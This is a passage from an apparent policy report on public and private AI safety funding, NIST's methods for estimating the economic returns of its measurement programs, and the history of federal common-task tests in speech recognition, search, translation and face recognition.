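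That calculation could be off by a wide margin, since one week may not be typical and the one-half is an assumption. It also leaves out salaries. Even so, federal money is probably a small addition to what a few companies spend on making their own models safer. This doesn't show whether those companies spend enough. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers recommended in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. Nobody has calculated the best level of spending, which Tassey considers necessary for measuring an underinvestment.

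Companies also fund outside researchers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon as saying it supports academic work on alignment through research awards and joint centers with universities, including the University of Southern California and MIT. The quoted statement doesn't include an amount.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI produced between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of these, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. The universities wrote 795 of the safety papers and the companies 383, although safety made up a somewhat larger share of the companies' output. Other researchers also cited the companies' work more, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations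 for safety research than any of the six universities.

These counts are approximate. The researchers used an AI model to help sort the papers by title and abstract, probably missed some of Meta's, and couldn't count unpublished company research. But the figures make it hard to argue that private firms neglect safety research in general.

### Donors and foreign governments

*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one researcher's hand-built database of the field, lists about $764 million in individual safety grants up to June 2026, including about $335 million from 2024 or later. Philanthropists supplied most of the money in the early years, but governments overtook them around 2023. Most of the largest government sums in the database came from foreign governments.

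| Government body | Itemized funding, millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 159 |
| UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | 74 |
| Canada | 36.5 |
| US National Science Foundation | 20 |
| Australia | 19.7 |

The British institute accounts for about eight times as much funding as the NSF. Its total appears to include money for setting up the institute as well as grants to researchers. The database leaves out donors' annual totals to avoid counting the same money twice. Investors have separately put about $268 million into start-ups that work on AI safety.

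The number of people in the field has grown too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research that year, twice as many as in 2022, and that another 500 worked on policy and other non-technical work. NIST's 93 AI positions are a noticeable addition to a field of that size, though not all are for safety.

The United States could let other countries pay for AI tests, just as a firm could let other firms pay. If the British institute publishes a good test, American companies can use it for free. CNAS replies that countries that lead in developing technical frameworks will have more influence over international standards, and that this influence brings economic and political advantages. Foreign institutes also can't be expected to have all the secret information that some American tests require.

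Private and philanthropic funding can also stop suddenly, which is why CNAS stresses continuity. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a four-year effort on aligning very capable AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. The FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in the first eight months of 2022. The exchange collapsed that November, the grants ended, and some recipients had to return money. Late budgets have made federal funding unreliable too.

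### Liability, reputation and the remaining gaps

A skeptic could reply that AI companies have more to lose from unsafe products than anyone else. A serious failure could bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so a sensible company will pay to prevent it. Kraprayoon partly agrees, and expects companies to cooperate with federal researchers because regulated industries and large business customers demand secure products. That demand is also a reason to expect companies to pay for some of the security research themselves.

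The incentive is weaker when nobody can trace a harm to one company, as when a failure emerges from many interacting agents. It is also weaker for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. Ordinary lawsuits are a fairer test of the skeptic's view because they have neither problem. Strauss and colleagues describe suits against Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, nearly 30 copyright suits against developers, and growing liability for invented legal citations. Yet only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with these or other high-stakes matters, which include persuasion, misinformation and the use of AI in medicine and finance.

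The companies may be studying these problems without publishing the results. Strauss and colleagues point out that releasing records of how people use a product could expose its maker to liability. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore lead a company to do more research and share less of it. The research would still protect the company's customers, but other firms would learn nothing from it, and the claim that safety research speeds up innovation depends largely on firms learning from each other's work.

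Low grant funding does not reliably show that a research area is neglected. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but it also counts roughly 34 papers on the topic in 2020 and 657 in 2025. Much of that work needed no dedicated grant, and some of it came from companies. Developers also work heavily on alignment methods and pre-release testing because they need both to sell their models. Public funding for more of this work is the most likely to pay for research that would have happened anyway.

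The case is stronger for common tests that let buyers compare rival products, for tests that depend on classified information, and for research on failures involving agents from several companies. Research on how AI affects people once it is in use also looks neglected, but money may not be the main obstacle. Only 6 percent of the universities' papers covered the high-stakes topics that the companies mostly avoided, barely more than the companies' 4 percent. Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to limited access, since the companies hold the records of what users ask and how the systems fail. An NSF grant could pay a professor to study those records, but it wouldn't require a company to share them.

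## How NIST calculates the return on a measurement program

Since 1992 NIST has regularly studied the economic impact of its own programs, often by hiring outside economists. These studies estimate what a program was worth to industry and compare that with its cost. NIST's headline figure, from 16 of these studies, is an average of $47 in benefits for every dollar spent. But half of the 16 found $8 or less, and NIST chose to study programs that already seemed to have helped industry. None of the 16 covers NIST's current work on AI.

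### Three measures of return

Economists discount later sums because a dollar today could earn a return in the meantime, which makes it worth more than a dollar next year. At a discount rate of r, a benefit of B dollars that arrives in t years is worth B / (1 + r)^t today. The studies that Link and Scott reviewed use a rate of 7 percent a year after inflation, which the White House budget office chose because it is roughly the average return on private capital.

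If Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and Σ means adding up all the years, the three standard measures are:

- Net present value = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)^t
- Benefit-cost ratio = [Σ Bₜ / (1 + r)^t] ÷ [Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)^t]
- Internal rate of return = the rate i at which Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + i)^t = 0

Suppose NIST spends $1 million today on a test method that saves industry $800,000 next year and $800,000 the year after. At a 7 percent discount rate, those savings are worth about $748,000 (800,000 / 1.07) and $699,000 (800,000 / 1.07²) today, or about $1.45 million in total. The net present value is about $450,000 and the benefit-cost ratio is 1.45. The internal rate of return is about 38 percent, because at that discount rate the savings would be worth the $1 million that NIST spent.

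Of the three measures, the ratio is the easiest to quote and to distort. *Methods for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Government R&D* (Tassey 2003) describes a NIST study that originally counted only the government's research costs and reached a ratio of 411 to 1. When the analysts added what industry had spent on certification, the ratio fell to 27 to 1, while the net present value fell only from $65.3 million to $63.1 million.

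Those figures imply that the benefits stayed at about $65 million while the costs rose from about $160,000 to $2.4 million. If the analysts had subtracted industry's costs from the benefits instead, the ratio would still have been about 400. A ratio may therefore be very high only because the analysts left a cost out of the denominator.

### What would have happened without NIST

The traditional way of valuing public research goes back to economist Zvi Griliches's 1958 study of hybrid corn. Analysts compare what government and industry invested in an innovation with the economic surplus it created. Surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay, plus what sellers earned above their costs. If research makes a product cheaper to produce and competition brings down the price, most of the surplus goes to buyers.

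This method compares the new technology with the old one, as if nobody else would have developed the new one. Link and Scott argue that this is usually the wrong comparison for NIST, because firms would normally have tried to replace the agency's work. In their counterfactual method, the benefit of a NIST program is the money firms would have spent on a replacement, plus any value they would have lost because the replacement was worse.

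Suppose a NIST test method costs $1 million and creates a surplus of $20 million, both in present value. The ratio depends on what industry would have done without it:

| What industry would have done | Benefit of NIST's program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole $20 million surplus | 20 |
| Spent $2 million on a method worth $15 million | $2 million saved plus $5 million of extra value | 7 |
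| Spent $3 million on an equally good method | $3 million saved | 3 |

In all three cases the test method was well worth developing. The ratio of 3 means only that the government developed it for a third of what industry would have spent. Link and Scott apply the same reasoning to hybrid corn. If seed companies would have developed it anyway, the public program should get credit for saving them the cost of the research, but not for the benefits of the corn itself.

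Analysts also have to decide how long industry would have gone without a replacement. In the study of sulfur in fuel, people in the industry thought it unlikely that anyone else would have developed NIST's measurement technique, so the analysts counted an unusually long 17 years of benefits and got a ratio of 113. In a study of thermocouples, which are electronic temperature sensors, most sensor makers expected industry to agree on its own methods within about five years, so the analysts counted five years of benefits and got a ratio of 3. The fuel industry is also much larger, so the choice of period explains only part of the difference between the ratios.

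### Asking companies

Nobody can observe what firms would have spent without NIST, so analysts ask the firms to estimate it. For the thermocouple study, they surveyed 7 wire suppliers and 12 thermocouple makers, nearly the whole American industry. The companies estimated how many extra years of staff time they would need without NIST to deal with foreign laboratories and settle measurement disputes with customers. The analysts multiplied that time by the cost of an employee. They also interviewed 10 companies that use thermocouples. These users probably gained more than the suppliers did, but the analysts could not quantify their gain.

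The answers are rough. Tassey warns that companies' accounts seldom contain the numbers analysts want, and that the engineers who know NIST's work often can't answer financial questions. Response rates depend heavily on NIST asking its own contacts to take part. Those contacts may also give generous answers, because they want the government to keep providing a service they use.

The timing of a study also matters. Link and Scott judge that the thermocouple study came too early, before industry needed the new standard that the analysts had set out to value. A study of cholesterol measurement came too late, after people had forgotten the period when NIST had probably helped most.

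None of the 17 studies that Link and Scott reviewed gives a statistical confidence interval for its estimate of the return, often because too few companies responded. Several do give upper and lower bounds.

### The electric meter study

A small NIST project on electric meters shows how analysts calculate a ratio. In 1992, utilities used more than 100 million meters to bill customers for $190 billion of electricity. NIST calibrates a few very accurate "standard meters", and manufacturers test ordinary meters against them. This makes the ordinary meters traceable to NIST, meaning that a chain of comparisons connects them to the national standard.

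Link (1995), in an economic evaluation of this work that NIST published, estimated the benefits at $3.3 million a year and the cost at $80,000, a ratio of 41. The benefits came from five estimates:

| Who benefits | What the estimate covers | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of standard meters | Cost of duplicating NIST's measurements | 600,000 |
| Makers of standard meters | Savings from NIST's improved accuracy | 70,000 |
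| Makers of ordinary meters | Fewer and easier disputes with utilities | 1,210,000 |
| Utilities | The same disputes, seen from the other side | 1,210,000 |
| State regulators, utilities and households | Quicker handling of customers' complaints | 186,000 |

The three American makers of standard meters told Link they would have to duplicate NIST's measurements if the agency stopped providing them. The $600,000 is the sum of their separate costs, on the assumption that they would not have shared a laboratory. Four of the five makers of ordinary meters estimated their savings from settling disputes more easily. The fifth, General Electric, said it benefited but declined to give a number, and Link counted its benefit as zero.

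Link did not ask the utilities how much they saved, but assumed they saved as much as the manufacturers because every dispute has two sides. These assumed savings make up 37 percent of the total.

To estimate the savings on customers' complaints, Link compared states that require traceability with states that don't. Regulators spent a median of 5.25 hours on a dispute in the first group and 12 hours in the second. Link multiplied the 6.75-hour difference by 340 disputes and by $38.85 an hour to get $89,000. Doubling this to include the utilities and adding $8,000 for households' time gives the $186,000. The 340 is the difference between 680 disputes in the states with the rule and 340 in the others, and the reason for using that difference is unclear. The states may also differ in other ways that affect how long a dispute takes. This item is only 6 percent of the total.

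The cost figure affects the ratio more. The project's budget was $230,000, but Link left out $150,000 that customers paid in calibration fees. Tassey argues, in discussing another study, that the cost to society is the same no matter who pays it. Counting the whole budget as the cost lowers the ratio from 41 to 14, and also removing the assumed savings to utilities lowers it to 9. Link was cautious elsewhere, though, leaving out $750,000 in start-up costs that makers of standard meters would have faced and NIST's free technical advice by telephone.

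Link also reports an internal rate of return of 428 percent. Without a record of costs and benefits over time, Link approximated it from the ratio:

i = (B/C) × k × (1 + g) + g

Here k is industry's cost of capital, which Link put at 9.75 percent, and g is the expected growth in benefits, 5.7 percent a year. The return is therefore 41 × 0.0975 × 1.057 + 0.057 = 4.28, or 428 percent. Because it is calculated from the ratio of 41, it isn't independent evidence. Tassey's 2003 list of NIST studies gives the same project a ratio of 12 and a return of 117 percent, with no explanation of the change.

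The smallest benefit in the table, from more accurate calibration, may be the most useful for setting a budget. By 1986 NIST's research had cut the uncertainty of its meter calibrations from 0.05 percent to 0.005 percent. The makers of standard meters valued this improvement at only $70,000 a year, about the same as the project's annual spending on research and equipment. Nearly all the measured benefit came from having a national standard that everybody accepts. The study is therefore good evidence against closing the project but weak evidence for expanding it.

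According to Tassey, NIST had expected better accuracy to be the largest benefit. After its managers learned how much it mattered to make disputes easier to settle, they put more effort into getting calibrations to industry quickly.

### The average of 47 to 1

NIST's summary page (2009, later updated) lists 16 studies of its laboratory programs and gives their average ratio as 47.

| Program | Year of study | Ratio |
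|---|---|---|
| Role-based access control | 2010 | 249 |
| Sulfur in fossil fuels | 2000 | 113 |
| Role-based access control | 2001 | 109 |
| Data encryption standards | 2001 | 102 |
| Fire simulation | 2001 | 101 |
| Reference materials for gases | 2002 | 21 |
| Insulating materials for computer chips | 2008 | 9 |
| Faster methods for materials research | 2009 | 9 |
| Standard for exchanging product designs | 2002 | 8 |
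| Laser and fiber-optic calibration | 2000 | 7 |
| "Superfilling" research for computer chips | 2008 | 6 |
| Construction automation, industrial | 2000 | 5 |
| Josephson voltage standard | 2001 | 5 |
| Text search | 2010 | 5 |
| Cholesterol measurement | 2000 | 4 |
| Construction automation, commercial | 2001 | 4 |

The 16 ratios in the table add up to 757, for an average of 47, but no program has a ratio close to that. The five ratios above 100 account for 89 percent of the sum, and the other eleven average about 7.5. The median is 8.5.

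Role-based access control, a way of deciding who can open which computer files based on their jobs, appears twice, and its two entries make up almost half of the sum. The 102 for data encryption is apparently the midpoint of a range from 58 to 145, and Link and Scott list the same study at 145.

An average of ratios also gives a small program as much weight as a large one, so it can differ from the return on the total money spent. If a $1 million program returns $100 million and a $100 million program returns $200 million, their ratios average 51 to 1, but together they return $300 million on $101 million, or about 3 to 1.

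A single study can greatly change the average. Link and Scott's list includes a NIST project on injectable bone grafts with a ratio of 5,400. If NIST had included it in the table, the average would have risen to 362, but the median only to 9.

High ratios can also come with modest totals. Tassey gives net present values for seven laboratory programs that NIST studied between 2000 and 2002. They total between $1.1 billion and $2.1 billion, spread over many years, and more than half of that comes from the programs on sulfur and data encryption. NIST's laboratories now cost about $840 million a year, though a dollar buys less than it did at the time of the studies.

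### How NIST chose the programs

NIST acknowledges on its summary page that it chose programs for their "perceived existence of industry impact (not randomly selected)". According to Tassey, laboratory managers propose candidates, and the screening questions include whether a project appears to have had a substantial economic impact and whether its industrial users are likely to answer a survey. Tassey expects random selection would have produced lower returns.

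Unsuccessful programs can also drop out after a study has begun. NIST hired a contractor to study its work on standards for asynchronous transfer mode, a technology for high-speed networks. The contractor soon found that rival technologies were winning the market and that industry was writing its own standards with or without NIST. Tassey explains that the study could have continued only as a forecast of future benefits. The study doesn't appear in Tassey's list of completed studies, so the average return leaves out a program that produced little benefit for its funding.

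In an earlier article, *Lessons Learned About the Methodology of Economic Impact Studies*, Tassey wrote that more than 20 NIST studies were "neither representative nor comprehensive enough to allow generalizations". NIST nevertheless concludes on the summary page that its 16 studies are together a "legitimate indicator" of its impact on industry because they cover many technologies. A varied set of studies can still be unrepresentative, since NIST could pick the best program from each of 16 fields. The studies are decent evidence that some measurement programs have paid for themselves many times over, but they can't be used to estimate the average return on NIST's laboratory budget.

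Link and Scott also warn readers not simply to compare ratios across studies, because the studies differ in whether they cover one stage of a supply chain or three, and in whether they include only the companies that responded, scale up to the whole industry, or project benefits into the future. NIST (2000) went further, stating that ratios "cannot be compared across different impact assessments", which would make averaging them hard to justify.

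### Benefits that nobody counted

NIST's defenders can reply that the ratios are too low because the analysts could value only some of the benefits. For both computer-chip programs in the table, the analysts counted savings on research but not the value of better chips. Studies often leave out the customers of the companies that deal directly with NIST. Tassey thinks that these customers often gain the most as a group, but each one gains so little that it has no reason to answer a survey.

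Some of the individual ratios may well be far too low because they leave out benefits. But Tassey cautions against automatically calling an estimate conservative because it is incomplete. If companies exaggerate the benefits that analysts count, the error could outweigh everything left out. Uncounted benefits also don't make the programs studied any more representative, since NIST might have underestimated the return on its best programs while knowing nothing about the rest.

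### More recent studies, and AI

Since Link and Scott's review, NIST has studied the economic impact of its Advanced Encryption Standard, a method of scrambling data that protects bank transactions and online shopping. In announcing the 2018 study, NIST put the impact at $250 billion over 20 years. The most conservative benefit-to-cost ratio was 29 to 1, and the ratio for the whole economy was 1,976 to 1, so the choice of whom to include changed the result by a factor of almost 70. *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996–2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2019) is the journal version. In the full report for NIST, Leech, Ferris and Scott thank "mostly unknown" respondents for completing a "relatively difficult survey".

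In *Calculating the Benefits of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2019), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier questioned the counterfactual because he thought people would have accepted and used other algorithms if NIST had not produced the standard. He still agreed that the benefits of a trusted common standard exceed its cost "by orders of magnitude".

NIST's list of studies it has funded (2020), last updated in December 2025, has 11 reports from 2017 onward. They cover subjects such as GPS, fire safety, neutron research and the Internet of Things, and several are about policy rather than the return on a program. None is about AI evaluation or CAISI, which NIST now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

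NIST (2026), a report published in January, proposes a way to assess the impact of AI standards and gives examples of how evaluators could use it. NIST's June 2026 guidance, *Metrics and Units of Observation*, calls benefit-cost analysis the "gold standard" but says it is often difficult in practice. It recommends treating standards for AI in manufacturing and for AI in quality assurance as separate projects, because they save money in different ways. By the same logic, a study of CAISI should separate its tests for dangerous abilities from its work on the statistics of benchmarks.

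The nearest precedent may be a 2002 study of software testing that the research institute RTI International did for NIST. Tassey reports that the study estimated that inadequate testing cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year, and that feasible improvements would save $22.2 billion. RTI surveyed software developers and users in finance and in the car and aerospace industries, then scaled up the results by number of employees. The study estimated the size of the problem, but not how much of it a NIST program could have solved or at what cost.

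An economist could apply the meter study's method to CAISI by asking AI developers what they would spend to replace its tests and their customers how much time the results save them. But Tassey notes that companies in some fast-moving industries can supply certain data only for about the past three years, because firms merge and staff leave. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so one refusal like General Electric's could leave a large part of the industry out of the estimate.

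## Public test programs in speech, search and face recognition

The best historical evidence that federal measurement work has helped AI comes from a series of public tests that began in the 1980s. NIST and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave competing research groups the same problem and published each group's results. Speech recognition, search and machine translation improved greatly over the following decades. Computers and the supply of data also improved, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from the tests.

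### The common task method

In each of these programs, all the groups work on the same task, such as transcribing news broadcasts. The sponsor gives them the same training data but keeps the test set hidden. It then scores every system with one metric and publishes the results, usually at a workshop where the groups explain their methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces this common task method to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA in the mid-1980s.

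Research on language technology had been much less formal. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered DARPA giving out money without requiring results. Groups built small demonstrations, and a good one made people say, "Oh my God it does that?" Then enthusiasm for AI collapsed and the money stopped. Church and Hestness write in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (2019) that Wayne got funding restarted by emphasizing evaluation. They think no other kind of program could have won American funding at the time.

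Suppose three groups ask a funder for more money to work on speech recognition. Group A reports an error rate of 5 percent, group B 12 percent and group C 20 percent. But A tested its system on one person reading digits, B on newspaper articles read aloud and C on telephone calls, so the funder can't tell whose method is best. The funder then gives all three the same 1,000 words of telephone speech. A gets 40 percent of the words wrong, B 21 percent and C 19 percent.

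The funder now has good reason to stop paying for A's approach, at least for telephone speech. A's researchers can also read the other groups' papers and switch to a better method. The gap between B and C is small enough to be due to chance, so the funder should probably keep funding both.

### Speech recognition

NIST has run speech tests for other federal agencies since 1987. Its main metric is the word error rate. NIST lines up a system's transcript with a correct one and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I):

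word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in the correct transcript. If a doctor says "the patient has no known allergies" and the system writes "the patient has known energies", it has deleted one word and substituted another, so its error rate is 2/6, or 33 percent. Every word counts equally, so leaving out "no", which reverses the meaning of the sentence, raises the error rate by the same amount as leaving out "the".

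DARPA and NIST made the task harder as the systems improved. In the early 1990s the tests used recordings of people reading newspaper stories aloud. They later switched to radio and television news, which has music, background noise and unscripted speech. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an article by NIST staff, gives the lowest error rate as 27 percent in a 1995 pilot test and 13.5 percent in 1998. The pilot used a single business program, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the lowest rate in 1997 as 16.2 percent.

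NIST also tested systems under a time limit, which pushes researchers toward systems that companies could sell. The most accurate system of 1998 took about 2,000 times as long as the recording, so it would have needed nearly three months to process an hour of news. With processing limited to 10 times the length of the recording, the best system had an error rate of 16.1 percent.

Some ideas from the tests reached the market. Cambridge University Engineering Department says its own system, HTK, showed that desktop dictation was possible, and that companies such as Dragon and IBM turned ideas from these research systems into products. This is a participant's account, but it traces the ideas from public test to commercial use. It also shows that the benefits weren't confined to the United States. IBM had the lowest error rate in the 1998 news test, but NIST found no significant difference between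 IBM's system and those of Cambridge and a French national laboratory.

Telephone conversations were harder to transcribe than news. In the early 2000s, when DARPA was starting a new program on the problem, error rates in NIST's tests were 25 to 30 percent, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*. In 2016 Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 5.8 percent on one set of conversations, slightly below the 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. The recordings came from a public test that NIST had run in 2000 and that a private laboratory was still using 16 years later.

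### The Text Retrieval Conference

NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to do the same for search. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) reports that until then the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents. Methods that worked on small collections often failed on realistic ones. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, was building a much larger collection for DARPA and persuaded the agency to share it. The first TREC had about 750,000 documents.

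Scoring a search engine is harder than scoring a speech recognizer because nobody knows every document relevant to a query. An assessor who spent 30 seconds on each of 750,000 documents would need about three years of full-time work to check them all for a single query.

TREC solves this problem by pooling. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for the query. NIST takes the top 100 or so from every list, removes the duplicates and has an assessor judge only what is left. If 30 systems took part and their lists overlapped heavily, the pool might contain 1,500 documents, which the assessor could judge in about 12 hours. NIST treats every document outside the pool as irrelevant.

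Pooling can therefore be unfair to a new kind of search engine. If the engine finds a relevant document that no earlier system ranked highly, the document counts as a mistake. The computer scientist Justin Zobel concluded in 1998 that TREC's pools probably missed many relevant documents, but that its comparisons between systems still looked reliable.

Search improved during TREC's early years. Rowe and colleagues cite a study by Buckley, Singhal and Mitra, who ran each year's improved systems on the original 1992 collection. Most systems improved significantly by 1997, and the researchers' own system, SMART, improved by 20 to 25 percent a year on one of the main tasks. The collection stayed the same, so the gains didn't come from an easier test, but they may have come from researchers learning the collection's quirks.

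One TREC paper led fairly directly to a company. In about 1994, Eric Brewer, a Berkeley computer scientist, was looking for help with search techniques. Colleagues pointed him to a formula that another Berkeley researcher, William Cooper, had published at TREC, and Brewer based the Inktomi search engine on it. However, Cooper might have published the formula elsewhere without TREC, and Brewer heard about it through colleagues on the same campus.

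### What TREC was worth

NIST hired RTI International, the research institute that conducted its 2002 study of software testing, to estimate the value of TREC from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues at RTI measured that value against a scenario in which TREC had never existed.

RTI advertised an online survey on TREC's email list and on that of the main professional society for search research. It based its estimates on the 93 of 404 respondents who said they worked for American organizations. Of these, 61 worked at universities and 28 at companies. Their companies accounted for 58 percent of the estimated research spending of all firms on RTI's list, and their universities for 47 percent of the academic total.

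RTI first considered asking what each organization would have spent to replace TREC, as Link had done for electric meters. But researchers found this hard to answer, and some said they would have worked on something else entirely. RTI therefore used contingent valuation, in which people say directly what something is worth to them. The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to the organization's research, then raised or lowered the amount until the answer changed. RTI calculated each amount as:

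(M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the annual fee for joining a data consortium, about $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university. N is the number of search researchers, R is the share of them whose work the respondent knows, and V is the cost of employing one for a year, about $146,000. X is the number of years the organization has used TREC. P starts at 50 percent and changes with each answer.

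For a company with 10 researchers and five years of use, the first amount would be (200,000 + 10 × 146,000 × 0.5) × 5, or about $4.7 million. If the respondent said no, the next amount would be about $2.8 million. The first amount is high, since employing those researchers for the five years would have cost the company only $7.3 million. RTI acknowledges that the first amount can influence the final answer.

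| Millions of 2009 dollars, 1991–2009 | Reported by respondents | Scaled up to all organizations on RTI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to companies | 90.2 | 125.9 |
| Benefits to universities and government laboratories | 14.8 | 27.1 |
| Total benefits | 105.1 | 153.0 |
| Total costs | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Benefit-cost ratio after discounting | 3.35 | 5.07 |

The costs include $29 million to run TREC and about $1 million for participants' travel and fees. One sentence in the study gives $41.7 million for running TREC, but the itemized costs add up to $29 million, which is also the figure in Link, Rowe and Wood (2011). RTI left out the time participants spent on TREC, reasoning that they would have spent it on research anyway.

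The benefit-to-cost ratio of 5 for TREC in NIST's list of 16 studies assumes that organizations that didn't respond to RTI's survey gained as much per dollar of research spending as those that did. RTI concedes that many people probably took the survey because they had benefited from TREC, so the ratio of 3.35, which counts only respondents' benefits, is safer.

The estimate also depends heavily on a few large answers. The 13 values that people at American search and software firms gave for past benefits averaged $6.5 million and ranged from $0.1 million to $27.6 million. The highest alone could account for about a quarter of the $105 million. Without it, the lower ratio would fall to about 2.5, if its benefits were spread over the years like the rest. On RTI's figures, the program lost money only if respondents overstated TREC's value more than threefold. This is possible with such a survey,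 but TREC probably paid for itself.

RTI also asked how much web search had improved between 1999 and 2009. On average, respondents said that people could find things 215 percent faster and that TREC had made 32 percent of this improvement possible. The 32 percent figure is the only direct estimate of TREC's contribution to progress in search, and it is an average of opinions from researchers, most of whom used TREC. It also conflicts with the view of Hal Varian, Google's chief economist. He credited TREC with reviving search research but told RTI that its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s, when the search companies' collections outgrew TREC's.

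RTI calculated from these answers that, without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching. RTI appears to have applied the full ten-year improvement to every year, including 1999. If search improved steadily instead, the same method gives about 2.2 billion hours. RTI sensibly left the saved hours out of the ratio.

Organizations abroad could also use TREC, and 153 respondents worked for them. These respondents estimated its past value to their organizations at $0.29 million on average, compared with $1.61 million for American respondents. Other countries paid little of the cost, but American organizations still seem to have gained more.

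### Machine translation and BLEU

DARPA began testing machine translation in the early 1990s. *The DARPA Methodology* (White, 1992) describes the aim as bringing translation alongside the agency's other work on speech and language. Translation is difficult to score because a sentence can have many good translations. People can judge the results, but this is too slow and expensive to repeat after every small change to a program.

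In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM, with some DARPA funding, published an automatic metric called BLEU. It compares a machine's translation with one or more human translations and counts how many short sequences of words they share:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the machine's single words that also appear in the human translation, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. BP is a penalty for translations that are too short. If the machine's translation has c words and the human's has r, BP is e^(1 − r/c) when c is smaller than r, and 1 otherwise.

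Suppose the human translation is "the committee approved the budget on Monday" and the machine translation is "the committee approved the budget Monday". All 6 words in the machine translation match, as do 4 of its 5 pairs, 3 of its 4 triples and 2 of its 3 four-word sequences. The fourth root of 1 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.67 is about 0.80. The penalty for being shorter than the human translation is e^(1 − 7/6), or about 0.85, so the score is about 0.67.

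Another machine might produce "on Monday the panel passed the spending plan". This is a good translation, but it scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the human one. BLEU works better over a whole test, where such cases partly average out.

NIST's *Benchmark Tests* page lists machine translation tests from 2001 onward. NIST soon adopted BLEU, an automatic scoring method, for these tests, and researchers could use it to check an idea in minutes. Google came first in translating both Arabic and Chinese into English in NIST's 2005 test, and the following year the company put its own statistical system into Google Translate.

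The same test exposed a weakness in BLEU. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the Arabic entry human judges ranked first came only sixth on BLEU. People had helped edit that entry, and its wording evidently matched the reference translations less closely. Organizers of later competitions used human judges again. Graham, writing for the OECD, describes tests in which organizers collect new documents from the web and many people rate the translations without knowing which system produced them.

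### Handwritten digits and faces

NIST's most widely used contribution to machine learning may be its collection of handwritten characters, which other people had to repair. NIST had released two sets, one written by Census Bureau employees and intended for training, and one written by high school students and intended for testing. The employees wrote more neatly, so a system could do badly on the test simply because the students' writing was different.

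In the 1990s, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges mixed NIST's two sets of handwritten digits to produce MNIST, with 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. It became a standard first test for image recognition. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) cites it as an example of a solved task, since even fairly simple programs now do better than people. NIST collected the digits, but private researchers at Bell Labs did much of the work that made them useful.

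For face recognition tests, developers instead train their software on their own photos and send it to NIST, which runs it on images the developers have never seen. In a search test, the software searches a large database for the person in a new photo. NIST's 2018 report, by Patrick Grother and colleagues, covered 127 programs from 39 developers and databases of up to 26.6 million photos. The best program failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, compared with 4 percent for the best one in 2014. By 2020 the failure rate for good-quality photos had fallen to about 0.1 percent.

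These averages hid large differences between groups of people. In 2019 NIST reported that many programs wrongly matched photos of two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as photos of two different white people. The gap varied widely between programs, so a buyer could use the results to choose a fairer one.

### How much credit the tests deserve

The face tests also show why falling error rates are weak evidence of what a test program achieved. The best program's failure rate was about 5 percent in 2010 and 4 percent in 2014, then fell by a factor of 20 over the next four years. NIST tested face recognition throughout, so the tests can't explain why progress sped up. Grother and colleagues attribute the improvement to convolutional neural networks, which developers had adopted in the meantime. Developers also supplied the large photo collections and powerful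 chips that these networks need.

More training data also helped speech recognition. The most accurate system in NIST's 2003 test got 20.4 percent of the words in telephone conversations wrong. The next year an IBM system cut this to 16.1 percent on the same recordings, using better methods and about ten times as much training data.

Even Wayne credits other factors besides the common task method. In a history of the field for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he and the linguist Mark Liberman also credit steady funding over several years, larger and more varied data, and rapidly growing computing power.

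But these causes aren't fully separate. Government sponsors paid for much of the early speech data, and if Church and Hestness are right, the funding itself depended on the tests. Subtracting the effects of data and money would therefore give the test programs too little credit. But an estimate that credits the programs with all the data and research they paid for would measure the effect of a large research budget, and a small increase in NIST's measurement work might achieve much less.

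The case for the tests is strongest for the late 1980s and the 1990s, when data was scarce, few companies were investing, and, according to Rowe and colleagues, no other organization was working on the problems that TREC solved. The tests probably sped up progress in speech and search, though nobody has made a good estimate of how many years they saved. By the 2010s companies had far more data and computing power than NIST, and the agency's main role in face recognition was to show buyers which products worked.

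### Benchmarks from universities

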